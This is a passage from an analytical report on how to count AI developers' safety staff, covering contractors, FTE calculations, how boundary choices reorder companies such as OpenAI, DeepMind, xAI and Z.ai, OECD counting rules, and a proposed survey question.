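Outsiders can't make these distinctions from published figures. The independent estimate of about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy covered the whole field and combined the three. A developer's 40-person policy department could have 30 people writing rules and ten lobbying, or the reverse, so the number with a good claim to count as safety staff could differ by a factor of three.

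### Contractors

Developers often need expertise their own employees lack. Anthropic works with outside specialists in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health, who help it choose difficult prompts and judge Claude's answers. It also consulted ThroughLine, an organization that supports people in crisis, about how Claude should respond when someone talks about self-harm. Such specialists can recognize when a refusal would do more harm than a careful answer, which an engineer without clinical experience might miss.

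Among contractors, specialist red-teamers have the strongest claim to count as safety staff. A virologist, for example, may recognize that a laboratory tip that seems harmless is the step a would-be attacker is missing. The company pays for this work to find dangers before release, so leaving it out would understate the company's safety effort. If contractors were excluded, replacing an employee with an equally good contractor would also lower the company's count.

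The argument against counting contractors is that they usually have less influence than employees. They may see a model for only a few days, work on questions the company has chosen, and leave before anyone decides what to do about their findings. A company that relies on them could also lose knowledge each time a contract ends. These are reasons to report contractors separately, though a good tester does useful safety work even on a short contract.

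Counting short-term contractors by headcount exaggerates their contribution. Suppose a company hires 400 testers for two weeks each before it releases a model. Together they supply 400 × 2/52, or about 15 full-time equivalents. If the company also has 50 permanent safety researchers, the testers make up 89% of the people but do less than a quarter of the work.

Even 15 FTEs may be too high, because the calculation assumes that every tester works full time for both weeks. If testers work 10 hours a week instead of 40, the total falls to slightly less than 4 FTEs. A company that knows how many hours its testers worked can avoid this assumption by dividing the total by the hours a full-time employee works in a year.

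The date of the count can mislead as badly as the unit. The company could truthfully report 400 people testing its model full time in the middle of the two weeks, and none a month later. An average over the year gives about 15, whenever the tests took place. It also removes any temptation to schedule a large test for the week when a rater asks for numbers.

An FTE measures time, not value. A virologist who tests a model for three weeks supplies about 0.06 of an FTE but might find the most serious fault in it. So a low FTE figure for outside experts is poor evidence that a company's tests were bad. FTEs have the same weakness for permanent staff, since a researcher can have one good idea in a year.

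EU rules for social networks offer a practical way to count contractors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires very large platforms to report the moderators they employ separately from those they hire through outside companies. Platforms must give totals in FTEs and explain how they calculated them. A moderator who speaks three languages is counted under each language but only once in the total. According to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*, companies had to start collecting data in this form in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026.

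The rules address a gap in the earlier reports. Google reports over 8,600 FTEs for YouTube but says the figure can include employees, vendors, temporary staff and independent contractors, so readers can't tell how many are Google's own employees. An AI developer with 30 employees and 15 FTEs of contractors working on safety could easily report the two numbers separately, and readers could then decide whether to count the contractors.

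Some outside testers should not appear in a developer's headcount. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the nonprofit METR have tested Anthropic's models. The first two are government bodies. Their staff may do the same kind of work as paid red-teamers, but adding them to Anthropic's count would make public spending look like the company's own.

Bug-bounty hunters are harder to convert into FTEs because the company may never learn how long they worked. In a bug bounty, a company pays whoever finds certain faults, such as a jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. Anthropic has an ongoing program of this kind for its defenses. Hunters can spend a month without finding anything, so counting only the winners would leave out most of the work, but a count of everyone who signed up would include people who gave up after ten minutes.

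Bounties can still be a good way to find faults, since they attract people whom the company would not have thought to hire. The amount paid and the number of valid faults reported are more informative than a guess at FTEs. The employees who run the program, check the reports and fix the faults should count as safety staff, and the company already knows their hours.

Data labelers are contractors or agency workers who write or rate examples for training a model. The same labeler might judge whether a model was right to refuse a question about poisons, then choose between two holiday itineraries. The refusal task is safety work by the same reasoning that applies to a post-training engineer, and the itinerary task is product work. Companies often buy labels by the task, so they should be able to separate the two.

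Suppose 1,000 labelers work full time for a developer and spend 3% of their time on refusals and other safety tasks. Counting them all would add 1,000 people to the safety headcount, while counting only the time they spend on safety would add 30 FTEs. Even the smaller figure could mislead readers who compare it with a team of 50 researchers, because an hour of labeling usually costs a company far less than an hour of interpretability research.

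## How much does the boundary change the comparison between developers?

Counting moderators, security staff and the other disputed groups as safety staff can move one developer above another, because these groups make up a different percentage of each company's workforce. That percentage depends on how many customers a company has and what else it sells. If it were the same everywhere, including these groups would raise every developer's safety share by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

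### An invented example

Companies A and B are fictional. A has 2,000 employees and does little except build models. B has 6,000 and also runs a popular consumer service that needs many moderators.

| Staff | A | B | A, % of employees | B, % of employees | A's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 120 | 90 | 6.0 | 1.5 | +4.5 |
| Post-training | 40 | 60 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
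| Trust and safety | 60 | 600 | 3.0 | 10.0 | -7.0 |
| Security | 80 | 300 | 4.0 | 5.0 | -1.0 |
| Policy | 20 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Everyone above | 320 | 1,110 | 16.0 | 18.5 | -2.5 |

A has the larger safety share under the narrow count, at 6.0% to B's 1.5%, but B has the larger share under the broad count, at 18.5% to A's 16.0%. Only the definition of safety staff differs between the two counts, so each company could truthfully advertise that it employs a larger share of its workforce on safety than the other does.

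The ranking of A and B depends only on whether trust and safety staff are counted. B's lead of seven points in that group outweighs A's lead of 4.5 points in researchers. A's extra point in post-training cancels B's extra point in security, and policy staff are 1% of both companies. The four disputed groups can be included or excluded in 16 ways, and B leads in exactly the eight that include trust and safety. Two raters who wanted to rank these companies would therefore not need to agree on whether to count policy staff.

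### The crossing point

A rater can also give disputed staff partial credit, for instance because they spend only part of their time on safety. The general formula is:

share = (n + w·m) / N

Here n is the number of technical safety researchers, m is the number of disputed staff, w is the weight given to each of them, and N is the total number of employees. A weight of 0 gives the narrow count and a weight of 1 gives the broad count. For the two companies:

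A's share = (120 + 200w) / 2,000 = 0.060 + 0.100w

B's share = (90 + 1,020w) / 6,000 = 0.015 + 0.170w

The two companies have equal shares, of 12.4%, when 0.045 = 0.070w, so w = 9/14, or about 0.64. A has the larger share (11.0% to 10.0%) if each disputed person counts as half, and B does (14.25% to 13.5%) if each counts as three-quarters.

Two companies tie at the crossing weight, which is one company's lead in research share divided by the other's lead in disputed share. If the lead in disputed share is the smaller one, the crossing weight is above 1, so no weight between 0 and 1 reverses the order. If the same company leads in both shares, it stays ahead at every weight. A rater can therefore tell whether a ranking is fragile from each company's research and disputed shares.

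A single weight for all four groups is crude, since the case for counting a post-training engineer as safety staff differs from the case for counting a moderator. Suppose a rater gives post-training staff a weight of 0.4, security 0.3, policy 0.5, and trust and safety 0.6. A then leads B 10.3% to 9.9%. If the rater raises the weight for trust and safety to 0.7, B leads 10.9% to 10.6%. Few people could justify choosing one of these weights over the other, so it would be sensible to call the comparison a tie. Whatever weights the rater gives the other groups, the trust and safety weight at which A and B tie stays between 0.50 and 0.79.

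Rankings by raw headcount are far more sensitive to the boundary than rankings by share. A has 120 researchers to B's 90, but B has five times as many disputed staff, or 820 more, so it overtakes A once each disputed employee counts as more than 30/820, or about 0.04, of a researcher.

### Changing the total

Suppose that all 90 of B's researchers work in a 1,500-person division that builds its models, and that the other 4,500 employees run the rest of the company. Dividing by the division's staff instead of the whole company's raises B's share from 1.5% (90/6,000) to 6.0% (90/1,500), the same as A's narrow share.

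There is a good argument for using the smaller total, since people who sell advertising have little to do with how carefully B builds its models. But the tie at 6.0% compares part of B with the whole of A, which also employs lawyers and salespeople. If 1,200 of A's employees build models, including all its safety researchers, A's share on the same basis is 10%, and A leads again.

A safety share is the fraction of a particular group that works on safety, so everyone in the numerator must also be in the total. If B divided its broad count of 1,110 by the 1,500 people in its model division, it would report 74%. If the division had only 1,000 people, it would report 111%. If only 120 of the disputed staff work in the 1,500-person division, the correct broad share is 210/1,500, or 14%.

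Google DeepMind's safety staff make up a very small share of the workforce if all of Google is counted. In *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, Olson (2026) put Anthropic's February 2026 staff at about 2,000 and Google's staff at 183,000. An independent researcher estimated in 2025 that DeepMind had 30 FTEs in technical safety. That is about 0.016% of Google's staff, but it would be 1.5% of a company the size of Anthropic.

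DeepMind's own staff are the fairer total for a narrow count of safety staff, but a broad count is difficult on that basis because some of the disputed staff may work elsewhere in Google. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised DeepMind to improve coordination between its safety team and Google's policy team, which suggests that some of the relevant policy staff are outside DeepMind. Leaving these staff out makes DeepMind look worse than an independent developer with the same protections.

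Adding a parent company's safety staff to both the numerator and the total still overstates a division's safety share if the rater leaves out the parent's other staff who work on the division's products. Suppose a division of 5,000 people has 100 safety researchers, a share of 2%. Its parent company has 150 security staff who protect the division's models, and adding them to both figures gives 250/5,150, or 4.9%. If the parent also has 3,000 people who sell and support those models, they belong in the total too, because an independent developer would have such people on its own payroll. Including them gives 250/8,150, or 3.1%.

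Meta poses a similar difficulty. If the total is the staff of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI Security Team that Meta named to the Future of Life Institute counts only if it works there. Meta's figure of about 40,000 people in safety and security is even harder to use. Most of them probably work on Facebook and Instagram, and many may be contractors, who would not appear in a total of Meta's employees. If Meta has fewer than 80,000 employees, 40,000 would be more than half its workforce.

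The best-known industry figure, from Olson's March 2026 column, depends on the same choice. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Google alone has over 16 times that total in employees, so the total must cover only DeepMind or some other part of Google. Including all of Google would lower the share to about 0.2%.

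Total headcount also changes over time. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If 200 of them worked on safety and that number stayed the same, OpenAI's share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep its share at 4.4%, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff by December.

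### Published counts for real companies

Only a few published figures allow a comparison of different boundaries at the same company.

| Company | Figure | Date | Staff covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 | August 2024 | AGI safety staff who remained, according to a former employee |
| OpenAI | 15 FTEs | 2025 | Full-time technical safety teams, by an independent estimate |
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Safety staff, without a published definition |
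| Z.ai | 20–30 FTEs | Late 2025 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams |
| Z.ai | 10+ FTEs | Spring 2026 | Safety Center, which does product safety |
| xAI | 3 or 4 FTEs | Mid-2025 | Three in a mixed team, plus one in product safety |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | March 2026 | Safety team, without a published definition |

OpenAI's figures differ the most. The figure of 200 comes second-hand from Mentat, which notes that Olson's method is undisclosed and that alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Error or growth could explain some of the gap between 15 and 200. If the independent estimate of 15 should have been a third higher, as one reader's figure for DeepMind implied, and OpenAI then doubled its research staff before March 2026, the count would rise to 40, still only a fifth of 200.

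Most of the gap probably comes from a wider boundary, unless the independent estimate was very inaccurate. The boundary also affects the industry-wide figure. Counting 15 safety staff at OpenAI instead of 200 would leave the four companies with 188 in total and lower their combined share from 3.4% to 1.7%.

Reorganizations are another possible cause, but they are too small to explain a gap of this size. OpenAI's reply for the Summer 2026 index named Johannes Heidecke as leader of Safety Systems, but by July 11 he was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The dispute over Preparedness followed in August. Any staff numbers in the reply could therefore have been out of date within months. But losing a team of 20 would reduce a count of 200 safety staff by only 10%.

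OpenAI and Google DeepMind also swap places between these counts. The 2025 estimate gave DeepMind 30 FTEs and OpenAI 15. Subtracting the OpenAI and xAI figures from Olson's total leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and DeepMind together, so DeepMind must have fewer than OpenAI's 200. OpenAI may have overtaken DeepMind between the two counts. Olson may also have included kinds of staff that OpenAI employs in larger numbers, or missed people elsewhere in Google who protect DeepMind's models.

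A change in which staff Z.ai counted could explain the whole difference between its two replies. If about 10 people did product safety work on both dates, another 10 to 20 in evaluation and post-training would make up the rest of the earlier figure. But the replies were about six months apart, so staff may have left, or Z.ai may have merged its teams.

For xAI, the boundary changes the count by one person, from three safety staff without the product safety team to four with it. The later report of two or three could reflect one departure, leave out the product safety employee, or be an informant's rough guess. It could also be an old figure, because Mentat does not date it separately from Olson's column.

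### Which orderings hold

A rater has to use the same boundary for every company to test a ranking fairly. The narrowest plausible boundary includes only researchers. The widest includes all four disputed groups, but not moderators whose work has nothing to do with an AI product. This exclusion matters for xAI, whose chatbot is built into the social network X. If a rater treated xAI and X as one company and counted all of X's moderators, the moderators would almost certainly far outnumber the four people xAI reported.

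With that exclusion, xAI seems to have fewer safety staff than OpenAI and Google DeepMind whichever counts are used. Its highest count is four, while the lowest counts for the other two are 15 and 30. Adding security and policy staff is unlikely to close the gap with OpenAI, because xAI is the smaller company. If OpenAI has 4,500 of the 11,000 employees in Olson's total and Anthropic has 2,000, only about 4,500 are left for DeepMind and xAI together. The main doubt is whether xAI has hired many safety staff since these counts were made.

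xAI's place is less secure when the measure is a share. Fifteen people out of 4,500 is 0.33%, and so is four out of 1,200. If xAI had fewer than 1,200 employees when it reported four safety staff, its share could match or exceed OpenAI's on the lowest estimate. On the estimate of 200, OpenAI's share is 4.4%, and xAI would need a workforce of about 90 to match it.

The order of the top three companies is uncertain under every boundary. Arb Research gives only upper limits, 5% of staff for Anthropic and 3% for both OpenAI and DeepMind, so its figures don't show which company leads. Olson's tally doesn't either, because Anthropic would need 89 safety staff to match OpenAI's 4.4%, and it is unclear how many of the remaining 170 people in the tally work at Anthropic.

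Even if Anthropic leads in research staff, a broad count could put OpenAI ahead. If Arb Research's limit is correct, Anthropic's lead is at most five percentage points, or 225 people at OpenAI's size in March 2026. OpenAI would therefore lead if the disputed groups' share of its workforce were more than five points higher than at Anthropic. A difference that large is easy to imagine, since Anthropic once expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security and related work. Arb Research also lists Safeguards among Anthropic's safety teams, so its figure may already include some disputed staff, which would make Anthropic's lead in researchers smaller and easier to overturn.

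Whether Z.ai or xAI has more safety staff depends on whether product safety counts. On a strict count of research teams, xAI had up to three people in 2025, while Z.ai reported none in 2026. With product safety included, Z.ai had at least ten and xAI had four. These figures are about a year apart, so they show that the boundary can reverse the order, but not which company had more safety staff at any one time.

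Some developers appear to have more safety staff than others only because the counts use different boundaries. Z.ai's 20 to 30 FTEs exceed the independent estimate of 15 at OpenAI, but Z.ai's figure includes a post-training team and OpenAI's doesn't. These figures don't show that Z.ai had the larger safety staff, because adding OpenAI's post-training engineers could easily reverse the comparison.

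### Why an FLI grade may not change

A different headcount would not automatically change a company's FLI grade, because no indicator is a staff count and reviewers set their own weights. If FLI's panel rated the fictional companies A and B, and a reviewer learned that B led on the broad count, no rule would require the reviewer to change either grade.

The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai an overall score of 0.62 in Summer 2025, when the company refused to say how many safety staff it had, then 1.12 after it reported 20 to 30 people, and 0.88 after it reported "10+". The scores rose and fell with the reported numbers, but the latest fall, between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, came with lower grades in Risk Assessment (D+ to F), Governance and Accountability (D to F), and Information Sharing (C- to D). Z.ai's grade in Current Harms rose from D to C-. Its grades stayed the same in Safety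 Frameworks (D-) and Existential Safety (F), where the size of a safety team would seem most relevant.

xAI's overall score changed little when its staff number disappeared. It reported four people in Summer 2025 and left the question blank in the next edition, but its score only slipped from 1.23 to 1.17. Four of its domain grades did change. Risk Assessment rose from F to D, while Current Harms fell from D+ to F, Governance and Accountability from C- to D, and Information Sharing from C+ to C. In the two domains where staffing seems most relevant, the Future of Life Institute repeated its earlier grades, a D+ for Safety Frameworks and an F for Existential Safety. xAI's score fell much further in Summer 2026, to 0.65, when it did not return the survey and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. That finding may have contributed to its drop from D+ to D in Safety Frameworks,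 but xAI lost more ground in Governance and Accountability, where it went from D to F, and in Information Sharing, where it went from C to D.

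## What would a sound counting rule say?

Government statisticians have long had to decide who counts as a research worker, and their rules are a good starting point for AI lab ratings. The standard guide is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that compares their economies. The OECD says the manual's basic definitions have stayed much the same for more than half a century.

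### What the Frascati Manual separates

The manual sorts the people who work on research and development (R&D) by what they do. Researchers create new knowledge, technicians carry out skilled tasks for them, and supporting staff, such as a project's administrator, contribute directly in other ways. Indirect support, such as running the canteen or guarding the building, doesn't count. A program manager on an alignment team would therefore count as supporting staff, but the Future of Life Institute's question leaves such people out.

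Statisticians also separate internal personnel, whom an organization employs, from external personnel, who work on its projects but aren't its employees. If the organization pays another firm to carry out a study independently, they record the cost but don't count the firm's staff. A virologist who spends three weeks on a developer's red team would therefore be external personnel, while a testing company contracted to do the work independently would appear only as spending.

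In the manual, staff are measured by both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTEs). Statisticians usually calculate FTEs from the hours people spent on R&D over a year. The OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* (2022) gives both figures for each occupation, with data from 1981 onward.

Most of this would work for a safety headcount, but the definition of R&D would not. That definition depends on whether work is new and its outcome uncertain, so it would include a researcher who makes models better at hacking and exclude an engineer who keeps a bioweapons classifier running. The rule on indirect support also needs an exception for staff who protect model weights, because they do more for safety than lobby guards do.

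Statistical offices generally keep each firm's answers confidential and publish totals for a sector or country. But a rater wants to publish each company's number beside its competitors', which gives companies a reason to withhold the number or make it look better.

### What a rater has to write down

A rater should first decide whether the count measures a company's effort on safety or what the company gives up for it. Effort is the better basis for a survey because companies can estimate their staff's hours.

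The rater then needs a list of the work that counts, with examples on both sides of each boundary. The OECD uses examples this way because a definition alone doesn't settle the questions that arise in a survey. A rule could count time spent teaching a model to refuse requests for nerve agents, but not time spent making its answers shorter. It should also specify how to classify work that does both.

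For staff who split their time, counting hours spent on safety is more accurate than the Future of Life Institute's current rule, which goes by each person's primary team. But a company can inflate its hours by attributing a little safety work to everyone. Also asking for the number of employees who spend most of their time on safety would expose this.

Contractors should have their own column instead of their own row, because "contractor" describes how someone is employed, not what they do. A contractor may test models, review content or label data.

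The total should cover everyone who works on the company's AI models and products, including people who sell them. For a developer that does little else, this is nearly all its staff. Google DeepMind would have to add people elsewhere in Google who sell, support or protect its models.

An average over a year prevents a company from choosing a flattering date, but it can hide a sudden loss. If a team of 40 loses half its members at the start of the last month, the yearly average is still about 38. The rater should ask for both the average FTEs over the year and the number of people at year-end.

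Finally, a table of results should show whether a company reported zero, left the question blank, declined to answer, or never returned the survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote "None" beside the four companies that had not returned its survey. That is clear enough in a table of survey responses but would look like zero in a table of staff numbers.

### A sample question

The following wording would put these decisions into practice:

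> For each kind of work in the table, please give:
>
> (a) the full-time equivalents over the year to June 30, with employees and outside workers in separate columns. Divide the hours people spent on the work by the hours one full-time employee works in a year. If someone did several kinds of work, split their hours among the rows.
>
> (b) the number of employees who spent more than half their time on it in June.
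>
> You may give a range if it has both a lower and an upper limit. Write 0 only if nobody did the work. If you decline to answer, please say why.

Here is how an invented company might answer.

| Work on AI models and products | Employees (FTEs) | Outside workers (FTEs) | Employees mostly on this work in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and control research | 70 | 5 | 72 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and behavior, including red teaming | 25 | 10 | 24 |
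| Post-training to make models safer | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Classifiers and defenses against jailbreaks | 45 | 0 | 48 |
| Investigation of misuse and content review | 40 | 60 | 41 |
| Protection of model weights, and limits on what models can access | 30 | 5 | 26 |
| Usage rules and risk frameworks, excluding lobbying | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Direct support for the work above | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All the work above | 255 | 95 | 250 |
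| Everyone who works on the company's AI models and products | 2,000 | 400 | Not asked |

Readers who disagree about who counts as safety staff can still use the same answer. A reader who counts only research and testing can add the first two rows and get 95 employee FTEs, or 4.75% of the employee total. Adding post-training and classifiers gives 160, or 8%. Counting everything, including outside workers, gives 350 out of 2,400, or 14.6%.

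The last column shows where the hours may be unreliable. The company reports 20 FTEs of safety work in post-training, but only eight people spend most of their time on it. At least 12 FTEs must come from smaller parts of other people's jobs, and those hours are harder to check. The total of 250 is eight more than the sum of the rows above it, because some people split a full-time safety job across several rows.

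This question would take longer to answer than the Future of Life Institute's current one, which is a serious drawback when the largest companies haven't given even an approximate number. A rater could make it easier by asking for ranges first and accepting answers that cover only some of the rows.

### How companies could improve their numbers

Under a broad rule, the easiest way to increase a safety headcount is to rename people's jobs. A company could move 60 post-training engineers into a department called "model safety" and report 60 more safety staff the next day, without changing what anyone does. With separate rows, readers could at least see that the whole increase came from post-training. Requiring companies to report hours spent on safety would also help, although a manager could still label more of the same week's work as safety work.

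A rule for counting safety staff should still work if companies change or redescribe their activities to get around it, and reasonable experts should apply it in much the same way. Westover and Sheffield (2026) want the same from a definition meant to help limit how fast AI improves. Their paper, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discusses which uses of computing power a company should count as making AI more capable.

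But their way of settling doubtful cases doesn't suit a count of safety effort. They would rather label harmless work "capabilities" than miss work that speeds up AI, which makes sense if the aim is to slow AI down. The same caution applied to staff would exclude almost anyone whose work also improved the product, including many people who prevent real harm.

A narrow rule also creates bad incentives. If only researchers count, a company gets no credit for ten engineers who fix a dangerous weakness, so it may hire ten junior researchers instead or give its engineers research titles. But a rule that counts reviewers penalizes a company for replacing 50 of them with a classifier that does the job better.

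Any rule can also encourage a company to hire people just to raise its count. Averaging over a year makes this less rewarding, since 20 people hired for the final month add only 1.7 FTEs, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing cheap hires over good ones. Publishing the headcount without attaching a fixed number of points to it would help. Companies would then have less reason to manipulate the figure, but also less reason to provide it.

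Random checks would make it riskier for companies to relabel other staff as safety staff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that companies disclosing their use of computing power should describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they say don't improve capabilities. An auditor could similarly choose 30 people at random from a company's safety headcount and look at what they did last month. If all 30 belonged there, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the list was wrong. If three didn't belong, the best estimate of the share wrongly listed would be 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 27%.

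A sample of thirty people is enough to catch gross exaggeration but too small to rank labs that are close together. The auditor would also need to sample staff who aren't on the list, or the check would miss safety researchers in other teams.

### Why companies keep the numbers private

Z.ai once cited confidentiality as its reason for withholding staff numbers. Other companies that withhold theirs have not explained why, but they may have good reasons. Team sizes can show competitors what a company is working on and whom they might recruit, and a number can go out of date within weeks of a reorganization. A company may also expect critics to quote a low figure without explaining whom it covers. Some companies may withhold the figure because it really is low.

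Ranges would address some of these concerns. A company could say that it has 50 to 99 FTEs in alignment research without revealing that the team has just shrunk from 90 to 70. If its total staff is 2,000, readers would know that the share is between 2.5% and about 5%. Two companies in the same range would have to tie, but this may matter little because the exact figures are so uncertain. Z.ai's "10+" would not qualify because it has no upper limit.

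A company could also let someone check the exact number in private. In a recent example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside reviewers worked with confidential evidence. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the report, but METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

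As a result, readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgment. A staff count should be easier to report. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but a rival would learn little of use from the number of people who review Claude conversations. An auditor could publish a range for each row and confirm that the company had followed the counting rule.

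Outside auditors may soon be able to check a lab's count of safety staff with little extra work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices and monitor important measurements.

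### What filings and laws require

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a detailed account of itself, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, and can be liable for false statements in it. US securities rules require the company to describe its workforce, including the number of employees, where this is important for understanding the business. They don't require a breakdown by function. Companies that volunteer one tend to use broad groups such as R&D, sales and administration, which would put a researcher who looks for deception in Claude in the same group as one who makes Claude better at coding.

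The same rules cover any staffing measures that managers focus on in running the business, if those measures are important to it. Anthropic could have some trouble arguing that safety staff are unimportant, since its stated public benefit purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. Still, the rules leave companies a lot of discretion, and no AI developer has to publish a safety headcount merely because it sells shares.

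California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover areas such as risk assessment, security for model weights and internal governance, but developers don't have to disclose how many people do the work. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for enough staff to manage severe risks, but it sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish a count.

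Either could still be useful to a rater. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing computing figures in a company's SB 53 framework at first, then moving them to financial disclosures or another place where false reporting has more serious consequences. A company could publish its headcount the same way. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That isn't much money for a large AI company, but it is more than it would lose by misleading a survey.

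### When AI does more of the research

A better count of people may become less useful as AI takes over their work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means more than helping. The concern is that AI will make more of the important decisions, such as what direction research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

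The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Claude could also have helped with much of the other 74% without leading it. But even a rough estimate that rises this fast is a reason to doubt that 50 researchers can do the same amount of work from one year to the next.

The safety share of staff could mislead if AI helps some researchers more than others. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. AI doubles what the other 900 get done but makes the safety researchers only 20% more productive. Safety researchers are still 10% of the staff, but their share of the work has dropped to 120 out of 1,920, or about 6%. If AI helped safety research more, perhaps because it could run thousands of tests overnight, the staff share would understate safety's share of the work.

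A sound rule would leave AI agents out of the staff count, because there is no sensible way to convert them into FTEs. A company can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and stop them at lunch, and it could easily run some just to raise the total. People are still needed to decide which problems to study, check the agents' work, and object when a result is too worrying to ignore. A headcount remains a reasonable measure of how many people can do that, though it doesn't measure how much research gets done.

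### Computing power and output

Computing power is the obvious measure to use alongside headcount, since it limits how many AI agents a company can run and how many experiments its researchers can do. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of July 13–20.

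A share measured over one week can rise without any increase in safety work. If safety work uses 6 units of computing power and other research uses 94, halving the other research between two large training runs would raise the safety share to about 11%. A yearly average would be more informative. The 6% also can't be compared directly with Arb Research's estimate that under 5% of Anthropic's staff work on safety, because Arb's total includes salespeople and lawyers.

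Classifying computing power is no easier than classifying staff. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 4% on other research and 4% on classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research counts as safety work, safety's share of research computing is about 6%. Adding the classifiers to both the safety work and the total raises that share to 11%. Much of the computing power that classifiers use also depends on how many customers the company has, as does the number of moderators.

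Westover and Sheffield define capabilities research very broadly, as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A safety share based on this definition would leave out most post-training. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for their purpose, but a rater who did the same would ignore staff whose important safety work needs hardly any, such as writing a risk framework or reading transcripts of a model's behavior. This is a good reason to publish headcount and computing power side by side instead of combining them.

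Measuring output would show what the people and the computers produced. The Future of Life Institute already counts publications, but AI may make that count less informative too, because a company that uses AI to write papers could publish twice as many without learning twice as much. A high count of weaknesses found is ambiguous, because it may mean that the testers are good or that the model is bad. For classifiers, a better measure would be how long outside experts take to get past them, if every company gave the experts the same access and time. Research on risks from models that don't exist yet has no comparably simple test, so a rater would still have to read and judge it.
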